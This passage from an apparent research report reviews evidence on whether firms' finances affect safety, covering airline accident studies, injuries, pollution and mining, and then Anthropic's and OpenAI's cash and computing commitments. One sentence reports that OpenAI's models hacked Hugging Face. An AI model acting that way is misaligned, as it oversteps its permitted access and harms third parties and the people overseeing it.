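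In the main estimate, a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level. An airline with 300,000 departures a year would expect 1.03 accidents a year at the higher rate and 0.95 at the lower one. It would have no accidents in 36% of years at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one, so nobody could detect the difference by watching one airline for a few years.

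Good managers might make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce this correlation even if money had no effect on safety. To test this, Rose added carrier fixed effects, which compare each airline only with its own average over the period. The estimated effect became larger and more precise. Lasting differences in management therefore can't explain the result, but changes over time still could, such as a new chief executive who improves both profits and pilot training.

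The table shows Rose's fixed-effects estimates as the change that followed a five-point rise in each financial measure. Working capital, her closest measure of unabsorbed slack, is short-term assets minus short-term debts, as a share of all assets.

| Carriers | Accidents after a higher margin | Reported incidents after a higher margin | Reported incidents after more working capital |
|---|---|---|---|
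| Small | 13% fewer | 19% fewer | 19% more |
| Medium | 9% fewer | 13% fewer | 7% fewer |
| Large | 3% fewer, not significant | 4% more | 9% more |

Rose found that profit mattered most at small carriers, those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, and had no clear effect on accidents at the six large ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for incidents but not for accidents.

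The last column shows that, with profit held constant, small and large carriers with more working capital reported more incidents. This is the opposite of what we would expect if spare money made airlines safer, and Rose found it difficult to interpret. Perhaps low earnings push airlines to cut corners while spare cash makes them less careful, but the figures depend on what airlines chose to report.

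### Reporting bias in incident counts

An incident is an event that endangered a flight, or could have, without causing death, serious injury or substantial damage. In the 1980s, the airlines Rose studied reported about 87 incidents and had three accidents per million departures, so incidents give researchers more data. But people can disagree about what was hazardous, and regulators often can't tell when an airline hasn't reported an incident. An airline that takes safety seriously may report more of its incidents and so look worse than a careless one. The increase in reported incidents at profitable large carriers may therefore mean only that they became more willing to report them.

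This bias can be large. Rose estimated that international flights had about 35% more accidents than comparable domestic flights but only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents. A different problem arose in the mid-1980s, when new software began automatically recording aircraft that flew too close together. As a result, reported near-collisions appeared to rise even if flying was no more dangerous.

Rose argues that reporting bias probably makes the link between financial trouble and incidents look weaker than it is for small and medium carriers. If airlines in financial trouble hide incidents, they should look safer than they are, yet they reported more incidents.

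The Poisson model assumes that the variance of the count equals its average, and it makes estimates look more precise than they are when the variance is larger. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) found larger variance in accidents and incidents at 94 American airlines between 1991 and 2018. Rose tested for this problem in the accident data and didn't find it, so her incident results are more doubtful than her accident results.

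In an ordinary Poisson model, Pérez-Granja and colleagues found that higher profits went with more accidents. Their coefficient was almost the same size as Rose's main one but had the opposite sign, though they measured profit relative to costs rather than revenue. Their second model separated the chance of having no accidents in a quarter from the number expected otherwise. Profitable airlines were more likely to have no accidents, but when accidents did happen, they were expected to have more of them and fewer deaths.

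I put little weight on the finding about repeated accidents. Only 8% of the observations with any accident had more than one. In the most extreme quarter, an airline's income was 51 times its operating costs, and a value that large can distort an estimate.

### Maintenance and new aircraft

Rose's model connects finances to accidents without measuring the precautions in between. Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, used a model in which an airline's financial condition can affect its safety investment, which can in turn affect accidents. The model also allows for the reverse effect, since an airline may spend more on safety in response to a crash. If the model ignored this effect, the airlines that spend the most on safety could appear to be the most dangerous.

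Wang and colleagues found that safety investment reduced accidents, but that an airline's financial condition appeared to affect neither investment nor accidents. Regulation may be part of the reason, since an airline can't easily skip a legally required inspection when money is short. Oster and colleagues point out that airlines build much of their maintenance and pilot training into operating schedules, and that labour agreements and regulations also govern this work.

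Thomas Walker, a finance professor, says in Concordia University's *Air accidents are more common among unprofitable and poorly managed airlines* (2024) that governments are strict about maintenance but let airlines decide how long to keep old aircraft, how much effort to put into training and which pilots to hire.

Gaba and Greve (2019) studied the first of these choices in *Safe or Profitable?*, which examined whether airlines replaced aircraft models with poor safety records. Replacement is expensive because an airline usually sells its old planes at a discount and pays a premium for new ones, yet less profitable airlines did it more readily. After accidents that destroyed an aircraft, low-profit airlines with good safety records increased their aircraft sales by 55%, and high-profit ones by 29%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*.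 Among airlines with poor safety records, those with low profits were 50% more likely to sell.

Gaba and Greve attribute this to managers prioritizing whichever goal seems more important for survival. A rich airline can survive the scandal of another crash, but a poor one might not. Small shipyards are also cautious after bad results, but the airlines' caution protects passengers.

A poor airline might also sell planes to raise cash, especially if an accident has frightened customers away. American safety inspectors treat aircraft sales as a possible sign of financial trouble. Sales figures alone don't show whether an airline sold for cash or to protect its reputation, but Gaba and Greve also found that low-profit airlines were more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst, which suggests that reputation mattered.

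In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve says that senior executives decide which aircraft to buy and know what a crash would do to the company. Managers further down may be cutting costs without seeing the effect on safety, and executives who suspect this may replace aircraft to compensate. A company can therefore become more careful about its largest decisions while becoming less careful in its daily work, so poor airlines are not necessarily safer overall.

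### Airlines close to their targets

Madsen's 2013 study covers 133 American airlines, which had 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007, ranging from fatal crashes to a collision between a plane and a baggage cart. According to BYU, an airline's accident risk was highest when its profits were close to its aspiration level, which Madsen based on the airline's recent results. The likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that profits were above or below that level. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

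An airline slightly short of its financial target can reach it by cutting safety spending, and one slightly above may make cuts to stay there. An airline far above its target gains little from such cuts. Small savings also won't help an airline that is far below, since postponing some training might save $5 million when the gap is $500 million. That airline also has good reason to avoid an accident that could put it out of business.

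This is nearly the reverse of March and Shapira's model, in which managers who focus on a target are bold far below it and cautious just above it. The difference may be that managers don't think of trimming a training budget as a gamble, because the saving is small and certain while the added danger is hard to see. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, and thinks people take risks to reach goals without realising it.

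Oster and colleagues object that Madsen doesn't show how airlines near their targets compromise safety, or whether they have more of the kinds of accident that cost-cutting would cause. If they skimped on maintenance, for example, mechanical failures should rise more than collisions with baggage carts. Pérez-Granja and colleagues' data do show a similar pattern, with more accidents expected at airlines with middling profits than at the most or least profitable, but they ranked airlines by profit, not by distance from a target.

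### Fuel prices and the wider economy

Airlines don't set the price of fuel, which makes up 20% to 30% of their operating costs, so if accidents rise after fuel becomes more expensive, bad management can't be the cause of both. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) compared monthly fuel prices with 1,628 mishaps at American airlines between 1990 and 2014. A 10% rise in the fuel price was associated with 8% to 9% more mishaps three months later, or about one extra every two months. Mishaps also increased after interest rates rose and after the stock market became more volatile.

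The fuel result is fragile because it was statistically significant only with the three-month delay. The results for interest rates and volatility remained significant with other delays.

Stamolampros also asked whether managers' decisions or stressed employees were responsible. The study used violations of workplace safety rules as a measure of the decisions and Glassdoor staff reviews as a measure of the stress. Violations rose with fuel prices and interest rates and were associated with more mishaps, while staff satisfaction had no clear effect. But the reviews covered only 80 months, versus 286 for the violations, so the study was more likely to miss an effect of stress than an effect of managers' decisions. Workplace violations also concern employees' safety, so they are only a rough guide to how an airline treats its aircraft.

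### Results from bond ratings and other countries

In *Financial health and airline safety*, Noronha and Singal (2004) used bond ratings, which reflect how likely a company is to repay its debts, instead of profits. Airlines with better ratings had fewer mishaps, and a rating one full letter higher was associated with a 10% lower probability of a mishap. Pérez-Granja and colleagues later misreported this finding in their introduction, writing that financially strong airlines were more likely to have an accident, although they gave the right direction in their literature review.

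Such mistakes are easy to make in this field, because a "negative relationship" with profit can mean either fewer accidents or less safety. Reviewers also disagree about a 1997 study of Canadian airlines by Georges Dionne and colleagues. Some say it found more accidents among the more profitable small carriers, while others say it found fewer among profitable carriers. Several agree that the airlines in the study that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents.

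*Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) has the broadest sample, covering 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. Profitable airlines had fewer accidents, as did those with well-qualified directors and stable leadership. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) focuses on boards and chief executives and uses finances mainly as controls. It also covers 372 airlines in 70 countries over the same years, so the two studies hardly count as independent evidence. Corvinus University's summary of that research, *Fly Safe and Choose an Airline Smartly* (2025), adds that airlines with more liquid funds and larger maintenance budgets had fewer accidents. The liquidity finding is the opposite of what Rose's working-capital figures suggest for small and large carriers, and it is based on accidents, which are harder to hide than incidents.

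### Why the results disagree

Profit is a poor measure of what an airline can afford to spend on safety. Groff (2008), in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, a report for the National Transportation Safety Board, explains that busier schedules can raise profits while exposing an airline to more accidents. Better training can lower both profits and accidents. An airline may even look healthy for a while because it spends too little on safety. Bond ratings partly avoid this problem, but only the largest carriers issue bonds. Noronha and Singal's result is therefore evidence of a connection between finances and accidents among large carriers, where Rose found no clear one.

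Madsen's pattern could also explain some of the contradictions. If accident risk peaks when profits are at an airline's target, higher profits bring more accidents at airlines below their targets and fewer at airlines above them. A straight line fitted to both groups could show accidents rising with profits, falling, or not changing, depending on how many airlines were above their targets.

Regulation can also hide the effect of finances on safety. Groff suggests that inspectors weaken the connection between finances and accidents by watching failing carriers more closely, and that preventing such a connection is arguably a central purpose of oversight. A study may therefore find no relationship because of the inspectors' work. Rose gives closer oversight and easier access to finance as possible reasons for the lack of an effect at large carriers.

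The studies suggest that financial weakness is more likely than wealth to reduce airline safety. The effect is modest and clearest at smaller carriers. The evidence is much better for low profits than for a shortage of cash, and nobody has shown that a large amount of extra money makes a safe airline safer.

### What differs for AI developers

An American airline needs two authorisations before it can carry passengers. The Department of Transportation checks its managers and finances, including whether it can pay its start-up costs and three months of operating expenses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks that it can operate safely. According to Groff, FAA inspectors then score the airline's financial stability, lowering the score if it postpones spending, sells assets or loses valuable suppliers. A low combined score for finances, safety and workforce leads to a closer review.

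Even this system can fail. In December 2005, a wing came off a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane near Miami, killing all 20 people on board. The airline had not properly repaired cracks in the wing. A government analyst had already raised concerns about flights the airline had cancelled for maintenance, but the FAA didn't change its inspections.

AI developers face no minimum licensing standards as strict as those for airlines, and the White House Accord is only voluntary. Their finances can therefore affect safety more, in either direction, so the modest effects at airlines may understate those at AI developers. Madsen likewise calls airlines a conservative test because they are so safe and heavily regulated.

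Rose's two explanations for why large airlines stayed safe in bad years have different implications for a company like Google. If inspectors kept the airlines safe, a large AI developer without such inspectors might cut corners on safety when its profits fell. If the reason was easy access to finance, a fall in profits should not make Google less safe either.

The financial measures used for airlines are also hard to apply to AI developers. Anthropic had an operating loss and a huge cash balance in mid-2026, so it would count among the struggling carriers by operating margin and among the strongest by liquidity. If Madsen is right, risk-taking depends on how close a developer is to its target, and a funding round might not change that if investors expect faster growth in return.

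Researchers also have no agreed equivalent of a departure for AI. One request may be for a spelling correction, while another may start a day of unsupervised programming. Flights differ too, but Rose could correct for distance because airlines reported it. In Rose's main model, carriers whose average flight was 350 miles longer had about 28% more accidents per departure.

AI developers publish few incidents and decide for themselves what to disclose, so the bias that Rose describes would probably be worse in their data. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its models hacked Hugging Face. In a simple count of incidents, it would look more dangerous than a developer that had the same problem and never noticed.

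## Safety after sudden changes in company finances

Good management can make an airline both profitable and safe, so comparing rich airlines with poor ones doesn't show how much money itself affects safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) describes the ideal test, which would take two identical firms, give one chosen at random extra money, and see whether its injury rate falls relative to the other's. Nobody can do this with real companies, but laws, court rulings and market prices sometimes change a firm's finances for reasons unrelated to its safety, as fuel prices did for airlines. Economists treat such events as natural experiments.

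Studies of sudden changes in company finances usually compare how safety changes over time at affected and unaffected companies. In an invented example, a tax cut benefits some factories but not others. Yearly injuries per 1,000 workers fall from 50 to 44 at the factories that benefit and from 50 to 48 at the rest. The estimated effect of the tax cut is a fall of four, because a fall of two would probably have happened anyway. This estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the tax cut.

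### Injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records for 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace only with itself in other years. Debt predicted injuries better than cash did. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year.

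A firm may borrow more because it is growing fast or in trouble, and either could cause injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed firms' cash flow. The table shows how injuries per hour worked would change after a gain or loss worth 14.6% of a firm's assets.

| Event | Effect on firms' money | Injuries per hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Firms could bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer | Not significant in one of two models when matched within industries |
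| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt due in 2008 struggled to replace it | 11.9% more | The two groups' injury trends already differed |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Dear oil gave oil companies more cash for their other businesses | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 companies benefited |

The actual gains were smaller. Firms that benefited from the tax holiday had foreign profits averaging about 4% of their assets, so the holiday reduced their injuries by only about 2.4%. Each event alone is weak evidence, but different firms gained or lost money in each, and three unrelated flaws are unlikely to have all produced the same result.

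Injuries were measured per hour worked, so a drop in work alone wouldn't explain the change. Care or equipment must have changed, but Cohn and Wardlaw couldn't tell which, because companies rarely track what they spend on safety. Safety managers told them that tight budgets hurt both. A firm short of cash might postpone maintenance, train fewer people, or keep using steel hoisting cables instead of buying synthetic ones, which recoil less if they snap. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

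Safety spending is easy to cut because the savings are immediate, while the benefits of spending come slowly and are hard to prove to investors. If an AI developer shortens a round of testing, for example, it saves money this quarter, and a flaw that the full round would have found may not matter for a year.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workers suffer more injuries after a firm breaks the terms of a loan, because its creditors gain more control and push it to cut costs. Jensen expected debt to stop managers wasting money, but a lender who wants lower costs may not distinguish between waste and maintenance. However, Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking any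 rule.

### Pollution and faulty products

Employers pay for part of the harm when their workers get hurt, through higher wages, lost production and insurance. Cohn and Wardlaw's rough estimate is $99,000 per injury. Pollution is a closer parallel to AI, because most of its victims have no dealings with the firm that harms them.

Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic releases by listed American companies between 1990 and 2014. They looked at three events that made money easier to get. The first was the 2004 tax holiday, so their evidence overlaps with Cohn and Wardlaw's. The second was a rise in the value of a company's property, which let it borrow more. The third was a flow of money into mutual funds that temporarily raised a company's share price and let it sell new shares on better terms. This third event is the closest of any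 in these studies to an AI funding round. Toxic releases fell by 8% to 18% after these events, averaging about 14%.

Companies short of money polluted more mainly because they spent 14% less on abatement, which means preventing pollution or treating it before release. Xu and Kim estimate that this saved the average company $7.14 million a year and cost the public $428 million. The $428 million is based on the Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $60 of harm for each dollar cut from abatement, so it is only as reliable as that figure.

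Companies also protected pollution abatement in areas with poor air quality, where regulators watched closely and penalties were heavy, and reduced it elsewhere. Small polluters, which get less attention from regulators, responded more to a shortage of money than large ones did. An AI developer short of money might similarly keep the tests that an outside auditor checks and drop the ones that nobody else sees, which could be a lot of tests because there are few binding rules on AI.

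*Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility* (Goetz, 2018) found a similar result by studying a change in American monetary policy that made it easier for some firms to borrow. Those firms' plants released fewer toxic chemicals and were more likely to adopt measures to reduce pollution.

In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that firms with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The paper's tests included two unexpected falls in cash flow across whole industries. Firms with more debt due when the credit crisis began also had more recalls.

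Recalls are a better match for AI releases than injuries are, but like airlines' incident reports, they depend partly on a firm's willingness to admit faults. If indebted firms are less willing, which seems likely because recalls are expensive, recalls understate the effect of debt. Recalls also don't show what went wrong inside the firm, such as less testing, cheaper parts or rushed production.

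### When good times raise the danger

So far, more money has meant less harm. In metal mining, it often meant more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied what happened at American mines when the price of their metal rose. In their model, a mine chooses its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximise

*pq* − κ*A*(*q*, *T*(*q*), *E*) − *RE*.

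Here *p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents and κ is what each accident costs the mine. *T* is safety training, which takes workers away from production, so a mine does less training when it produces more. *R* is the cost of financing equipment, which falls when the mine's finances improve.

A higher price can increase or reduce accidents. It makes every hour of digging more valuable, so the mine digs more and trains less, but it also makes equipment easier to finance, so the mine buys more of it. Extra cash from elsewhere only makes equipment cheaper to finance, so in the model it always reduces accidents.

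Charles and colleagues used quarterly prices for 16 metals between 1983 and 2015 to study how price changes affected safety at American mines. These mines produce too little to affect world prices, which change for outside reasons such as Russia selling off its aluminium after the Soviet Union collapsed. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10%, its workers worked about 3.3% more hours in the next quarter. Injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5%, and violations of safety rules by about 1.3%. Violations that inspectors blamed on serious negligence by the operator also rose. New miners accounted for some of the extra injuries, but miners with more than six months at the mine also got hurt more often.

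These estimates are not fully consistent. The number of injuries rose by only about 1.4%, less than half as much as hours, so injuries per hour should have fallen. The mismatch probably arises because mines often have no injuries in a quarter. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a small amount to every figure, and after that adjustment a mine's injury rate can appear to rise simply because longer hours make at least one injury more likely. The study is therefore better evidence that high prices increase total harm than that they make each hour more dangerous. The violations suggest less care, although inspectors also have more to find at a busier mine.

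To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose owners also mined other metals. If the price of silver rises, the owner of a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on the gold mine, but gold is worth no more than before. When the prices of an owner's other metals rose by 10%, injuries at the mine fell by about 0.2%. The prices of randomly chosen metals that the owner didn't mine had no effect, which makes a coincidence less likely.

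An AI funding round probably resembles a rise in the price of the main metal a mine produces. Investors pay the most for AI companies when they expect AI models to earn the most, which is also when using chips and researchers for safety means giving up the most valuable alternative work. Google is a partial exception because it can fund AI with advertising income. A good year for advertising would be more like a rise in the price of silver for a gold mine that also sells silver, and would better test how money alone affects safety.

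Even better finances might not relieve the pressure if investors also raise their expectations. Charles and colleagues cite a 2017 finding by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel that listed firms that only just met profit forecasts had higher injury rates than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Madsen found a similar pattern at airlines close to their profit targets.

### Firms with less to lose

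Money can also affect safety by giving a firm more to lose. A study of how much a firm can pay for precautions can't isolate this effect, because a richer firm has both more to spend and more to lose. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found an event that separated these two effects.

American law makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites, which can bankrupt them. Some appeals courts used to make a parent company pay for an insolvent subsidiary that it controlled or could have controlled. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent had to pay as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant directly. Courts in some parts of the country already took this view, so the ruling changed little there. This let Akey and Appel compare plants in those areas with plants elsewhere, including plants that belonged to the same parent.

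Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They adopted 15% to 17% fewer abatement measures in the production process, such as modified equipment. Abatement through operating practices, such as better record keeping, didn't change noticeably. Neither did output or employment, so the extra waste came from less investment in precautions rather than more activity.

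The increase came mostly from subsidiaries close to insolvency, as judgment-proofness would predict, since a parent's protection from liability matters only if its subsidiary can't pay. But it was also concentrated among parents in or near financial trouble. These companies may have cut abatement because they needed the money more urgently elsewhere, so even this study doesn't completely separate the effect of judgment-proofness from that of a cash shortage.

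A company's wealth can be a poor measure of what it stands to lose. A rich AI developer could offer its riskiest service through a subsidiary with few assets. If courts did not hold the parent liable for harm the subsidiary caused, the parent's wealth would give it little reason to be careful.

Chemical companies seem to put their most polluting activities in subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research on 7,400 American businesses owned by the 67 largest chemical groups. A firm can also leave dangerous work to a separate company. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of enormous liabilities encourages firms to split off stages of production, which can leave hazardous work with small firms that could never pay for the damage. Poorer firms would then tend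 to do more of the dangerous work, even if lack of money had not made them careless.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies the opposite change, which made it harder for small firms to escape their liabilities. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy insurance for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record.

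Under the rule, small producers' environmental records improved substantially, both because they took more care and because they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is the best evidence so far for the compulsory insurance that Trout recommends, but the Texan insurers could look at years of drilling records, and nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. A similar rule would also push AI development towards the largest companies, which would help only if they were more careful than smaller ones, as the larger drillers were.

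Old oil and gas wells can remain hazardous after their income has dried up. Owners should plug wells at the end of their lives, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells earning little money were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. These wells produced about as much as similar wells that kept the same owner, but their new owners were less likely to plug them. An AI developer in financial difficulty might likewise sell an old model to a company that would keep it running but couldn't afford to monitor it.

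A company can remain safe, or even become safer, when its profit incentives get stronger. From the late 1990s, American utilities whose prices were set by regulators sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers, which could keep more of what they earned. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and that some safety measures improved. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, and the regulator can shut an unsafe one, so a profit-seeking owner has reason to prevent faults. By contrast, an AI model with a dangerous flaw can keep earning money until somebody notices and makes the developer withdraw it.

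### Relieving a shortage and adding to abundance

The studies of injuries, pollution and recalls mostly compare firms that are short of money with firms that are less short of it. They show that many firms skip precautions they would take if they could afford them. It doesn't follow that a firm that can already afford every precaution it wants will take more when it gets another $10 billion.

The mining model shows why the two cases might differ. Extra money makes safety equipment cheaper to finance, but this benefit mostly disappears once a mine can borrow easily. A higher metal price still increases the revenue lost for each hour spent on training instead of production. So as a firm gets richer, good times should improve safety less, while the incentive to produce more remains.

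Charles and colleagues compared mines that stood alone with mines whose owners had others. Owners of several mines can move money between them, so they are less likely to run short. When the price of the metal a mine produced rose by 10%, its injury rate rose by about 0.7% if it stood alone and by about 1.6% if it belonged to a larger group. The difference was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, and companies with several mines may differ from the others in other ways. Still, this is some of the only direct evidence on better-financed firms, and it suggests that price rises increase injuries more at these firms.

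Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates contain a similar hint. In an appendix, they matched workplaces within industries and let the effect of the tax holiday vary with a firm's debt. In one model, the holiday reduced injuries only at firms whose debts exceeded about 16% of their assets. Injuries rose at firms with less debt, and would have risen by 32% at a firm with none. In the other model, that rise is about 3% and isn't statistically significant. These estimates are too far apart to establish the size of the effect, or even that it exists. But the pattern is what one would expect if money helps firms that lack it and makes financially comfortable firms less careful.

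The windfalls in these studies were also small by AI standards. The tax holiday released profits worth about 4% of an average firm's assets. A single funding round can multiply a young AI developer's assets, so extending the results to windfalls that large is guesswork.

Even a developer with as much cash as Anthropic may have none to spare, because its commitments to buy computing power could be several times larger than its cash holdings. It could then behave more like a manufacturer in debt than one with plenty of cash, and new funding might make it safer.

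The evidence is more useful for predicting what happens when money runs out. In the credit crisis, injuries rose at firms that had a lot of debt due just as lenders stopped lending. An AI developer that owed its chip suppliers billions when investors lost interest would be in much the same position, because it could cut its safety budget that same week but couldn't get out of its contracts.

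## Where AI developers' money goes

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has promised its suppliers several times more money than it holds. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from documents that journalists have seen. Google and Meta publish accounts, but AI is only part of their business.

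### Anthropic's cash and contracts

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, including $19.3 billion in short-term investments, as thezvi notes. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that the money earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public and, separately, to seven technology companies. It expected about $104.8 billion from the two sales after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

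Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports two large costs behind the loss. Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing capacity under expensive short-term contracts because demand exceeded its supply, and it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

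Computing is the largest expense. In 2025 it accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and the contracts can run for many years. Published totals for these contracts vary widely, partly because Anthropic kept signing new ones and partly because journalists counted different things. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the deals named in the October filing, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) counted only new agreements.

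| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $55 billion | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| End of June 2026 | $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| Draft prospectus | About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements | thezvi |
| Draft prospectus, September | $518 billion | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations | Business Standard |
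| October filing | $417 billion | Agreements made since the end of 2025 | Hindustan Times |
| October filing | $782–807 billion | Named deals, including estimates and maximum amounts | Tom's Hardware |
| November filing | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases | The Tribune |

The last two totals are not comparable because they cover different deals. The October tally includes $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more of Google's chips and about $20 billion for chips from AMD. The November total leaves out both because neither has a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Without them, the October tally is $637 billion, $258 billion less than the November total. Other deals that the October filing mentioned but did not describe may explain much of the gap. Adding the two unpriced deals to the November total instead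 brings Anthropic's planned spending to more than $1 trillion.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "substantially all" of its $895.4 billion in contractual commitments is for computing and infrastructure. About half is due before December 2030, and the contracts run through 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

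### How a rich company can be short of money

Anthropic owes many of these payments whether or not it uses the computing power, but many of its customers pay by usage and can leave because they have no long-term contract. Five customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Muppidi and Hirsch report. At the third quarter's revenue pace of $68 billion a year, losing those five would reduce Anthropic's annual revenue by about $17 billion without reducing its bill for reserved capacity.

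Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of September, and the share sales bring that to about $237 billion. It owes about $70 billion within 12 months and $447.5 billion before December 2030, so its payments after the first year average about $118 billion a year. Excluding computing and the donation charge, its third-quarter costs were about a third of revenue. The rough calculation in the table assumes that this share stays the same and that Anthropic buys no computing power beyond what it has already ordered.

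| Yearly revenue | Left to pay for computing | Surplus or shortfall after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half the third-quarter pace) | $23 billion | $95 billion short |
| $68 billion (third-quarter pace) | $45 billion | $73 billion short |
| $136 billion | $91 billion | $27 billion short |
| $204 billion | $136 billion | $18 billion over |

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the $237 billion would run out in the second half of 2030. With half that revenue, it would run out about a year earlier. To pay the whole bill from sales, Anthropic would need about $177 billion a year, or 2.6 times its third-quarter pace. Revenue would pass $177 billion a year in three more quarters if it kept growing by 47% a quarter.

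Anthropic's financial slack therefore depends on how much its managers expect revenue to grow. If they believe that revenue will triple, nearly all of the $237 billion is free for other uses, but if they fear that growth has stopped, they need all of it for contracts they have already signed. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it expected tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold.

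After the first months of 2027, the company can cancel its chip rental deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. Few of its other large contracts allow it to leave unless the supplier fails to deliver. It also has a $15 billion bank credit line and can draw up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google by issuing notes that convert into shares.

Other companies have also borrowed on Anthropic's behalf. One company, set up for the purpose, borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying the rent, Broadcom and the lenders could lose money. Anthropic's owners therefore don't bear all the risk of its expansion, which is the condition for risk-shifting, though the lenders presumably charged for that risk.

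### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI uses a lot of hardware, but on 31 March 2026 it had no debt, and it had spent only $46 million on equipment and other capital in the previous three months, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It had also committed to about $665 billion of purchases, mostly to rent data centres and chips, which do not count as debt. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because no major agency has given it a credit rating, as *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports. A researcher who measured potential slack by debt relative to equity would miss this and conclude that OpenAI had plenty of room to borrow.

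OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and used up about $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). It now expects to use up $45 billion over the whole year, an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. Its earlier forecasts for 2026 were about $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion later that year and $25 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

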